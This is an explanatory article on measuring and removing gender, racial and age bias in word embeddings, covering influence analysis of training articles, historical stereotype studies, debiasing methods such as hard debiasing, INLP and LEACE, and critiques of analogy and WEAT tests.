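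The researchers could not check the estimate for a single article, because GloVe starts from random numbers and two training runs on the same text give different scores. The science–arts effect size in the *Times* averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, while the most influential article shifted it by an estimated half of one per cent. They therefore removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles, retrained GloVe five times without each set and compared the average score with the estimate. The estimates accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the retrained scores in all four combinations of corpus and test. Where a removal reversed the bias, the estimates were too small but still ranked the sets correctly.

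Of the 40 sets of articles that the method selected, 38 changed a score significantly when removed, compared with 2 of 36 sets chosen at random. Removing the 1,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to the science–arts bias, 0.07 per cent of the corpus, reversed the bias. The table gives the results of the same test on Wikipedia, alongside those of a simpler method that selects articles by recomputing WEAT from pointwise mutual information. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the bias reversed.

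| Articles removed | Share of the corpus | Change in effect size, Brunet's method | Change in effect size, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | 0.10% | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | 0.34% | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | 1.02% | −187% | −67% |

The selected articles also affect bias in vectors trained with programs other than GloVe. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 most bias-increasing *Times* articles, less than 1 per cent of the corpus, the effect size in word2vec vectors fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors solved analogy puzzles about as well as before. This is good evidence that the association comes mainly from the text rather than from GloVe itself.

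Much of the effect of removing these articles comes from rare test words, as in the toy case, so the result doesn't show that a thousand articles hold most of the sexism in a newspaper. The rarest science word in the test was "astronomy" and the rarest female word was "hers", and many of the most influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers". The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how far the removals moved it. WEAT averages over only eight words in each of these sets, so a few articles that shift one rare word can change the overall score. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate the test.

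### What the influential articles are about

Most of the 50 most influential *Times* articles fit the theme of the test. Obituaries of male astronomers and an article on 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men, increased the bias. Interviews with female doctors and scientists, and reports on oestrogen treatment, reduced it.

The article that reduced the measured stereotype second most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". It is about discrimination against women in pay and recognition, but it lowers the measurement because it puts words for women near words for astronomy. A newspaper that often reported on the shortage of women in science could therefore get a lower bias score than one that ignored the subject.

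Some of the most influential articles contained male or female words from the test but none of its science or arts words, only synonyms for them. The synonyms have similar vectors to the test words, so an article that puts "she" near a synonym of "physics" also moves "she" towards "physics". Searching the corpus only for sentences that contain both "she" and "physics" would miss these articles.

### Vectors as a record of the twentieth century

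Vectors trained on old books might show what earlier generations associated with women or immigrants, if vectors summarise the text they come from. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used nine sets of word2vec vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on Google Books and a corpus of historical American English. They measured an occupation's gender lean by comparing its distances from the average vector for male words and the average vector for female words.

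"Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes" (2018) first measures how far the vectors for occupations lean towards words for men or words for women, using modern vectors trained on Google News. Women's share of an occupation in 2015 accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in its lean, and occupations with equal numbers of men and women leaned very little. The historical vectors were noisier, and in the worst decade women's share accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation. But the relationship was similar from decade to decade, so a given lean corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. The average lean towards men shrank between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women entered more occupations.

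In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words in the historical vectors. This does not match the census, although differences in how often male and female words occur can also make vectors lean toward one gender.

Garg and colleagues used lists of common surnames to represent ethnic groups, which worked less well. An occupation's association with Hispanic surnames accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in Hispanic workers' share of each occupation in 2010. For Asian surnames the figure was 6.5 per cent, which was barely significant. "Professor", "scientist" and "physicist" were among the ten occupations most associated with Asian surnames in the news vectors, which matches the "model minority" stereotype more closely than it matches the census. The method could not cover Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those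 of white Americans.

In a 2017 preprint of the same study, Garg and colleagues also tracked adjectives over time. "Hysterical" was one of the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" moved closer to women. Words for intelligence moved towards women, especially after the 1960s, but words for appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910 to "inhibited" and "passive" in 1990. The researchers link the largest shifts to the women's movement and to Asian immigration after 1965. The timing fits, but they could not test whether these events caused the shifts, and they caution that books from 1910 may not reflect what most people thought at the time.

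Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, extended the period to 1800–1999. They used vectors trained on 850 billion words of English-language books and followed 14 groups, including Irish, Native American, old, fat and poor people. They searched 14,000 words, including 600 character traits, for those closest to each group, rather than choosing a short list in advance. The closest traits changed considerably over time, but their average positivity or negativity changed much less. A related study, *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, found no meaningful trend in the average negativity of words near 58 stigmatised groups between 1900 and 2000. So the change from "barbaric" to "passive" does not by itself show that attitudes improved. Charlesworth argued in an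 interview with Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that a society can appear to make progress while hidden messages persist.

### Comparisons between countries

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained separate word2vec vectors for 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.), using English-language tweets from 2018. For each place, they measured how far themed sets of words, such as words about government or crime, leaned towards women, and compared the results with statistics on the gap between women and men.

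Government words were more strongly associated with women in countries where women had more political power, and this association accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in an index of political empowerment. It accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in educational attainment and in health, so the link was specific to politics. Among US regions, the strongest link was between pay and words such as "dangerous" and "toxic". Women earned relatively less where these words were associated with women, and the association accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the pay gap.

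These percentages are probably too high. The program used a fifth of the places to choose which words in each set to keep, then included that fifth when it measured the fit. The researchers also compared eight sets of words with 18 international statistics, so chance alone would produce some matches. However, none of the four sets of random words accounted for more than 9 per cent of any statistic. English-language tweets may also come from an unusual minority in countries where most people speak another language. Mauritius contributed only 98,000 tweets, compared with 10 million from each of the largest countries after sampling.

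*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) applied translated WEAT lists to vectors from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from web pages in 75. Associations of men with careers, mathematics and science were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. One might expect the opposite if vectors simply mirrored women's opportunities. Friedman and colleagues measured different associations in a single language, so both results can be right. But the claim that vectors reflect society is too vague to test until someone specifies which feature of society they should reflect.

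### Women portrayed as younger than men

Age is a good subject for such a test because researchers can compare people's actual ages with how others portray them. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, in language models and in official US statistics.

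The main set of images came from Google searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. The team had collected the images for an earlier study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). Three people placed each face in one of seven age bands, such as 25–34 or 35–54. Women appeared younger than men by 0.37 of a band on average, and by 0.71 of a band in images from Wikipedia.

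Those judgments could reflect a stereotype, so Guilbeault and colleagues also used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in photographs from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

In the official figures, an occupation's share of women did not correlate significantly with the median age of its workers in any year from 2011 to 2023. In 2023 the correlation was −0.05 across 594 occupations. The researchers could compare the images directly with official figures only for five broad industries, because the government did not publish age by gender for single occupations. They matched 867 of their categories to occupations in these industries. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but the images showed men as older. In management, men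 were older, and the images exaggerated the gap.

#### The same pattern in text

Guilbeault and colleagues tested text by adapting a method from *The Geometry of Culture*. In that paper, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans measured social class in a century of books along a line from "poor" to "rich" and checked the results against surveys. Guilbeault and colleagues built one line from female to male and another from young to old. They used contextual vectors from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and defined each end of a line by 50 sentences, such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy" for the gender line. They then placed all 3,495 categories on both lines.

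Categories that were more male also tended to be older, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" was near the young, female end and "chairman of the board" near the old, male end. Eight other models, including word2vec, GloVe and GPT-4, gave similar results.

This correlation is much higher than the near-zero one in the workforce, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because many of the 3,495 categories are not occupations and a position on the young–old line is not an age in years. The line may also partly measure rank. For word2vec and GloVe, the words for "old" included "senior", which appears in many job titles, and an intern is junior by definition. If men hold more of the senior posts, some of the correlation would reflect that fact rather than a mistake about age. The longer word list the researchers used as a check also contains "senior".

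#### Effects on people and on a chatbot

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether the pattern influences people's judgments. They recruited a representative sample of Americans, and 459 finished the task. In half of the design, participants searched Google for a picture of someone in a given occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before making the same estimates. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. The researchers randomly assigned who searched for occupations, but participants picked their own pictures, so people who already associated a job with young women may have chosen pictures that matched.

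The last experiment, run in June 2024, tested GPT-4o mini, the model behind ChatGPT. The model wrote 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model then scored the résumés for quality, it generally gave higher scores to older applicants, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The experiment shows the same association in a system's output, but it cannot show that the association passed through any particular set of vectors.

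### Accurate record or distortion

Delecourt told Dylan Walsh of the University of California that the age gap was a "statistical distortion of reality". Garg and colleagues, by contrast, used the vectors' match with the census to argue that vectors can serve as historical evidence. A calculation in their preprint provides the strongest evidence for choosing between these readings, because it tests them against each other on the same vectors.

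The researchers studied occupations for which they had both the actual share of women and the stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. Taken separately, the ratings explained 66 per cent of the variation in the occupations' gender lean in the Google News vectors, and the share of women explained 41 per cent. When a regression included both, only the ratings significantly predicted the lean. Where people overestimated how female a job was, the vectors tended to err in the same direction.

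This result weakens the idea that the lean mostly follows who does the job, which the high correlation Caliskan and colleagues found with labour statistics had suggested. The vectors seem to reflect what people believe about jobs, and those beliefs are partly accurate. However, the ratings and job shares are themselves correlated, so their effects are hard to separate, and the crowd workers may not represent the public. The ratings had also correlated only moderately with Bolukbasi and colleagues' own measure, which used a single pair of words instead of lists.

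"Distortion" covers at least two processes that require different data. Writers and photographers choose whom to portray and how to describe them. The IMDb photographs involve only the choice of whom to portray. The ages are correct, and actresses may really be younger than actors, but film stars are a poor sample of the workforce. Calling a 40-year-old woman a "girl" is an example of distortion in how people are described. A count of the people in the corpus, with their real ages and jobs, would distinguish the two processes. The table lists what an investigator might find for the association between a job and a gender.

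| Finding | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The lean follows the job's real share of women, and jobs with equal numbers have no lean | Accurate record |
| The lean follows the share of women in an earlier decade | Outdated record |
| The lean follows the share of women among the people the text mentions, which differs from their share of the workforce | Distortion through the choice of people |
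| The lean remains after matching the women and men in the text by number and seniority | Distortion through description |
| The lean changes from one training run to the next | Noise from training |

The statistics have to come from the same country and period as the text. Garg and colleagues did not quite meet this condition when they compared Google News articles from several years with the 2015 workforce. Brunet and colleagues' method could then test the explanation. If obituaries of male scientists produce an association, removing them should weaken it more than removing the same number of other articles that contain the same words.

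Comparisons also need to match the specific group being studied, because an embedding could be accurate about women and Black workers overall but wrong about Black women. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) measured how 143 occupations were associated with combinations such as race and gender, then compared those associations with the actual make-up of the occupations.

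No such statistics exist for how pleasant a name is, so an investigator can only compare the vectors with attitude surveys from the same period. A close match would show that the vectors accurately reflect a prejudice.

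## Removing bias from word vectors, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, researchers have tried to remove gender and racial associations from word vectors without losing the rest of their meaning. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) divides the methods into those that change the training and those that edit finished vectors. Editing takes much less computation because it doesn't require retraining on a large corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this second approach in 2016.

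### Deleting the gender direction

Their main method, hard debiasing, uses the gender direction g that they had computed from ten pairs such as she–he. It first neutralises every word that ought to have no gender, by removing the word's component along g and rescaling the rest to length 1:

new w = (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|, where w_g = (w · g) g

It then equalises pairs that should differ only in gender, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather":

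new w = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (w_g − μ_g) / |w_g − μ_g|

Here μ is the average of the pair's two vectors, μ_g is the component of μ along the gender direction g, and ν is μ without that component. Both words end up with the same component ν perpendicular to g, and their components along g are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions. The first coordinate is gender, with female positive, and the second stands for everything else.

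| | Original | After neutralising | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| grandmother | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| grandfather | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.71, 0.70) |
| Similarity of babysit and grandmother | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of babysit and grandfather | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Neutralising alone leaves "babysit" closer to "grandfather", because "grandfather" has the larger second coordinate. The average of the two grandparents is (0.10, 0.70), so ν is (0, 0.70), and each word gets a gender coordinate of size √0.51, or about 0.71, on its own side of the gender axis. In two dimensions every neutralised word ends up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but in a real embedding the other 299 dimensions keep the words apart.

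Equalising also destroys some useful distinctions. Lawmakers can "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a program that predicts text needs to know that. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version, which looks for one linear transformation T of all the vectors that minimises

|(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW|² + λ |(TN)ᵀ(TB)|²

W contains all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The left-hand term penalises changes to the similarities between words, and the right-hand term penalises any gender component that remains in neutral words. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

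After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6 per cent of the 150 best-scoring she–he analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19 per cent. The vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and they still paired "ovarian cancer" with "prostate cancer". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. Soft debiasing removed less of the bias.

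### Keeping gender in one coordinate

Hard debiasing depends on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. It also deletes information that medicine and social science may need. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised both objections and proposed gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), which concentrates gender in the last coordinate of each vector during training. Users can then keep that coordinate or drop it. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

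J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe error. J_D is the negative of the distance between the summed last coordinates of male words and those of female words, so minimising it pushes the two groups apart. J_E keeps gender out of the other coordinates:

J_E = Σ (v · w_a)², summed over the neutral words

In this term, w_a is a word's vector without its last coordinate, and v is the average difference between the vectors of the male and female words in a list of pairs. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

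In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average size of occupation words' projections onto the he–she direction was 0.080 with GloVe, 0.052 with GN-GloVe and 0.019 with hard debiasing. Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. One test sentence is "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", and a matching sentence replaces "he" with "she", which goes against the stereotype. The table gives the program's F1 scores.

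| Vectors | Stereotyped sentences | Reversed sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe with hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap, and the pronoun program's score on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points. The program also learned from its own training text, which may account for some of the remaining gap. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that GN-GloVe cannot remove bias from existing vectors, relies on fixed lists of male, female and neutral words, and does not debias the words in those lists.

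### Training against an adversary

Another way to change the training is to add an opponent. An encoder turns a text x into a vector h(x), and a task classifier c uses the vector to predict a label y. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to guess a sensitive attribute z from the same vector. With L as the prediction error, the two sides have opposing goals:

adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

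encoder and task classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

Engineers insert a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. The same error that trains the adversary to predict the attribute therefore trains the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial training on models that predicted a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. During training, the adversary's accuracy at predicting a demographic attribute fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance, so the attribute seemed to have been removed. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its vectors to measure attribute leakage, the degree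 to which a classifier can recover the attribute.

| Attribute | Task | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race | Mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | Mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | Mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

A likely explanation is that the encoder only had to fool the adversary in its current state, while the new classifier could train on fixed vectors. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and multiple adversaries all helped, but none removed everything. A program assigned the race labels from the tweet's words and its author's location, so the language was unusually revealing of race in those two rows. Even so, an adversary's failure during training is poor evidence that an attribute has been removed.

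### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, similarly tested the hard-debiased news vectors and GN-GloVe. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and labelled the rest male or female by their projection on the he–she direction in the original vectors. Then they checked whether they could still predict these labels from the debiased vectors.

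The clustering test used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without using their labels. The neighbour test counted the male and female words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated the result with the word's original bias. The classifier test trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine) on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000.

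| Test | News vectors, before | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent in the clustering and classifier tests. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEATs that compared men's and women's names on career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. All three associations remained significant in both sets of vectors, though the science association was borderline after hard debiasing (p = 0.047). Gonen and Goldberg reported only p-values, which do not show how much the associations shrank.

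Gonen and Goldberg called stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and worried more about software that screens job applicants. With either debiasing method, a classifier trained on past hiring decisions could still learn to prefer some words typical of men's résumés, then extend the preference to other such words because their vectors are close.

The clustering result probably looks stronger than it would for ordinary vocabulary, because the test used extreme words. The most female words in the news vectors included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate many such words by topic, without using gender. The debiased vectors are still a problem, however, because a hiring system could also use topic as a stand-in for gender.

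### Why the bias survives

The gender direction, g, accounts for little of the similarity between two words. The average occupation in the news vectors has a cosine of 0.08 with g. If two occupations both lean towards women by that amount, g contributes 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their dot product. If their similarity is 0.40, deleting g and rescaling the vectors changes it to (0.40 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or 0.396, so the two words are almost as close as before.

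Words with the same gender stereotype also share many other neighbouring words in the corpus, so their vectors remain similar after the gender direction is removed. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

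These remaining links are the indirect bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues had described, and they had reported that hard debiasing reduced it somewhat. After debiasing, the words much closer to "softball" than to "football" were mostly baseball terms such as "infielder", and "receptionist" had moved down the list. Gonen and Goldberg objected that these were only examples, and that Bolukbasi and colleagues had not measured indirect bias across the whole vocabulary before and after debiasing.

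### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction is not enough, a program can look for more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then deletes the direction that the classifier used. For two groups, the classifier is a single vector w and the deletion is a projection:

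P = I − w wᵀ / |w|²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every projected vector Px has a dot product of zero with w, so the classifier gives all words the same score. The program then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. The overlap between clusters and gender, on a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect match, fell from 100 to 0.31 per cent, and none of the three WEATs remained significant. Learning the directions from data worked better than taking them from hand-picked pairs such as woman–man. After the researchers removed ten directions, a linear classifier reached 54.4 per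 cent accuracy if the directions were learned and 80.7 per cent if they came from hand-picked pairs.

The neighbour correlation for professions only fell from 0.852 to 0.734. The accuracy of the kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, so one classifier's failure is not enough to show that the information is gone.

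INLP also reduced gender bias in a classifier that predicted people's professions from short online biographies. The bias in each profession was the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. With BERT vectors, INLP cut the root mean square of this gap over 28 professions from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

### Erasure in a single step

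*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, but according to the paper, the extra rounds probably do not remove subtler forms of bias.

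*LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University and other institutions, proves a theorem that explains why one projection can be enough. Linear predictors can learn nothing about an attribute from a set of vectors if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Learning nothing means that no linear predictor has a lower expected error than the best constant guess under any convex measure of error (the usual measures are convex).

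Half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average error on a group is at least its error on the group's average vector. If every group has the same average vector, the predictor can do no better than a constant guess, because its output is the same for each average.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance:

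r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the overall average μ and applies W, a rescaling that makes the data vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes that part. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, and with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this becomes:

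r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

Averaging over each group confirms that the difference between the group means goes from δ to zero. The method doesn't require training a classifier, and it runs about a hundred times faster than an earlier one that searched for the projection by gradient descent.

On BERT vectors of the same biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158 and improved accuracy by less than one point. The higher gap is the more realistic figure for anyone who trains a new system on erased vectors.

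### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE guarantees only that linear predictors cannot recover the attribute from the data used to compute the edit. Small differences between groups can reappear in new data, and a nonlinear classifier may recover the attribute completely. For example, if the men's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0) and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

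Preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute may not be practical. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can do this without damaging the vectors unless they know in detail how the data arose, because the vectors could in principle hold the attribute in encrypted form. *Shielded Representations* (2023) made partial progress with repeated projections based on the gradients of nonlinear classifiers. It reduced the neighbour correlation for professions from 0.852 to 0.598, compared with 0.73 for INLP.

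He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if an attribute correlates with the label a system is meant to predict, making the groups' averages equal either removes the vectors' linear information about the label or leaves the attribute linearly readable among items with the same label.

An invented case shows why. Suppose 80 of 100 nurses and 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and one coordinate is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Women then average 0.6 on it and men average −0.6. One way to make both averages zero is to subtract 0.6 from every woman and add 0.6 to every man:

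| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Nurses still score higher than surgeons on average, but within each profession the coordinate now reveals each person's gender. It also makes female nurses look less like nurses than male nurses do.

He and colleagues worked with images, but the proof applies to vectors of any kind. In all four models they tested, attributes of celebrity faces remained detectable within label groups after LEACE. They proposed a variant that equalises the averages within each label group without removing what the label itself reveals about the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in their work on the biographies, where they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

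### Which similarities should remain

The neighbour test may count some ordinary similarity of meaning as bias. Ravfogel and colleagues, who include Gonen and Goldberg, caution that "chemist" may count as male after INLP because its neighbours are other scientific words that originally leaned male. "Chemist" and "physicist" are close in meaning, so a method that separated them would damage the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already made a similar point about "footballer" and "football". A neighbour correlation of zero is therefore the wrong target, but nobody has established the right value.

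The pronoun results of Zhao and colleagues, though they predate Gonen and Goldberg's paper, still count in favour of hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. They show that these methods can halve a measured gap in a working system even though they leave most of the clustering in place. This benefit is limited to systems whose errors come from the direct link between occupations and gendered words, so it does not extend to résumé screening, where the danger comes from the clusters themselves.

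Some researchers would rather separate gender from particular concepts than delete it. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, distinguishes meaningful associations from invalid ones and develops a method, OSCaR, that decouples two groups of directions, such as those for gender and for occupations. Dev also tests whether the vectors keep correct information about gender.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model and gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The contextual vectors for occupations often kept the stereotypical gender association despite the pronoun. Deleting gender from such a model would remove the stereotype, but it would also remove the information that this plumber is a woman.

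### Several biases at once

Most of these methods treat one attribute at a time, but stereotypes about Black women, for example, are not just the sum of those about Black people and those about women. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, tried to reduce racial and gender bias together. They used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology in which people judge groups by their warmth and competence. Debiasing along these two dimensions does not require a separate direction for each group. Ali Omrani and colleagues had applied this idea to word vectors in 2023.

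Kocadag and colleagues computed a warmth direction from 15 pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "fake", and a competence direction from 15 others, such as "able" and "unable". They created more than 1,600 compound identities by combining each gender word with each race word, either adding the two vectors or joining them end to end. They then compared three edits: subtracting a bias direction from every vector, removing each vector's component along that direction, and a partial projection that removes less.

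Two tests measure the quality of the debiased vectors. The coherence test ranks warmth and competence words by their similarity to the identities before and after debiasing, then correlates the two rankings. The quality test measures the share of analogies that the debiased vectors complete correctly. The table shows averages across the three edits.

| Vectors | Race only: coherence, quality | Gender only: coherence, quality | Both: coherence, quality |
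|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.960, 0.053 | 0.960, 0.040 | 0.999, 0.027 |
| GloVe | 0.969, 0.190 | 0.957, 0.237 | 0.999, 0.111 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.920, 0.130 | 0.883, 0.106 | 0.998, 0.127 |

Removing bias for both attributes together lowered the share of correct analogies from word2vec and GloVe by roughly a third to a half compared with removing it for only one. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which also draws on a database of general knowledge, showed no such loss. Partial projection preserved the rankings best but gave the fewest correct analogies with word2vec and GloVe.

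Kocadag and colleagues conclude that the approach extends to combined identities with little damage, but their evidence is weaker than it appears from the coherence scores. They give no analogy scores for the compound vectors before debiasing, so the lower scores may come from combining the words rather than from the edits. If debiasing had removed stereotypes about warmth and competence, the rankings of warmth and competence words should have changed, so the correlation of 0.999 in the coherence test could mean that the edits did very little. They did not measure the bias that remained in the vectors or the effect on any application.

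## Whether the tests measure what they claim

Researchers judge embeddings and debiasing methods mainly by analogies and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Critics have found that the results can depend on a rule in the search software, the choice of test words, how common those words are and the shape of the vector space. They also disagree about whether a bias score predicts unfair treatment by a system that uses the vectors. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that the field has no standard for the evidence a new measure needs, so researchers defend their measures with a mix of intuition, experiment and theory.

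### Analogies that exclude the obvious answer

To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the usual program looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor)

The formula allows "doctor" itself as the answer, but the software does not. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the original word2vec program, the popular library gensim and the code of Bolukbasi and colleagues all exclude the words in the question. An invented case shows why this matters:

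| Candidate | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "doctor" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| nurse | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

"Doctor" has the higher total, largely because every word has a similarity of 1 with itself. Once the program excludes "doctor", "nurse" comes first. The result looks like a stereotype about doctors, although "doctor" is almost equally close to "man" and "woman" in this example.

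Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and repeated some well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

| Query | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to x | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to x | homemaker | computer programmer |

However, the answers without the rule are not evidence that the vectors are fair. Without the rule, the program also returns "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74 to 21 per cent. A program that mostly repeats a word from the question would return "doctor" whether or not the vectors contained a stereotype.

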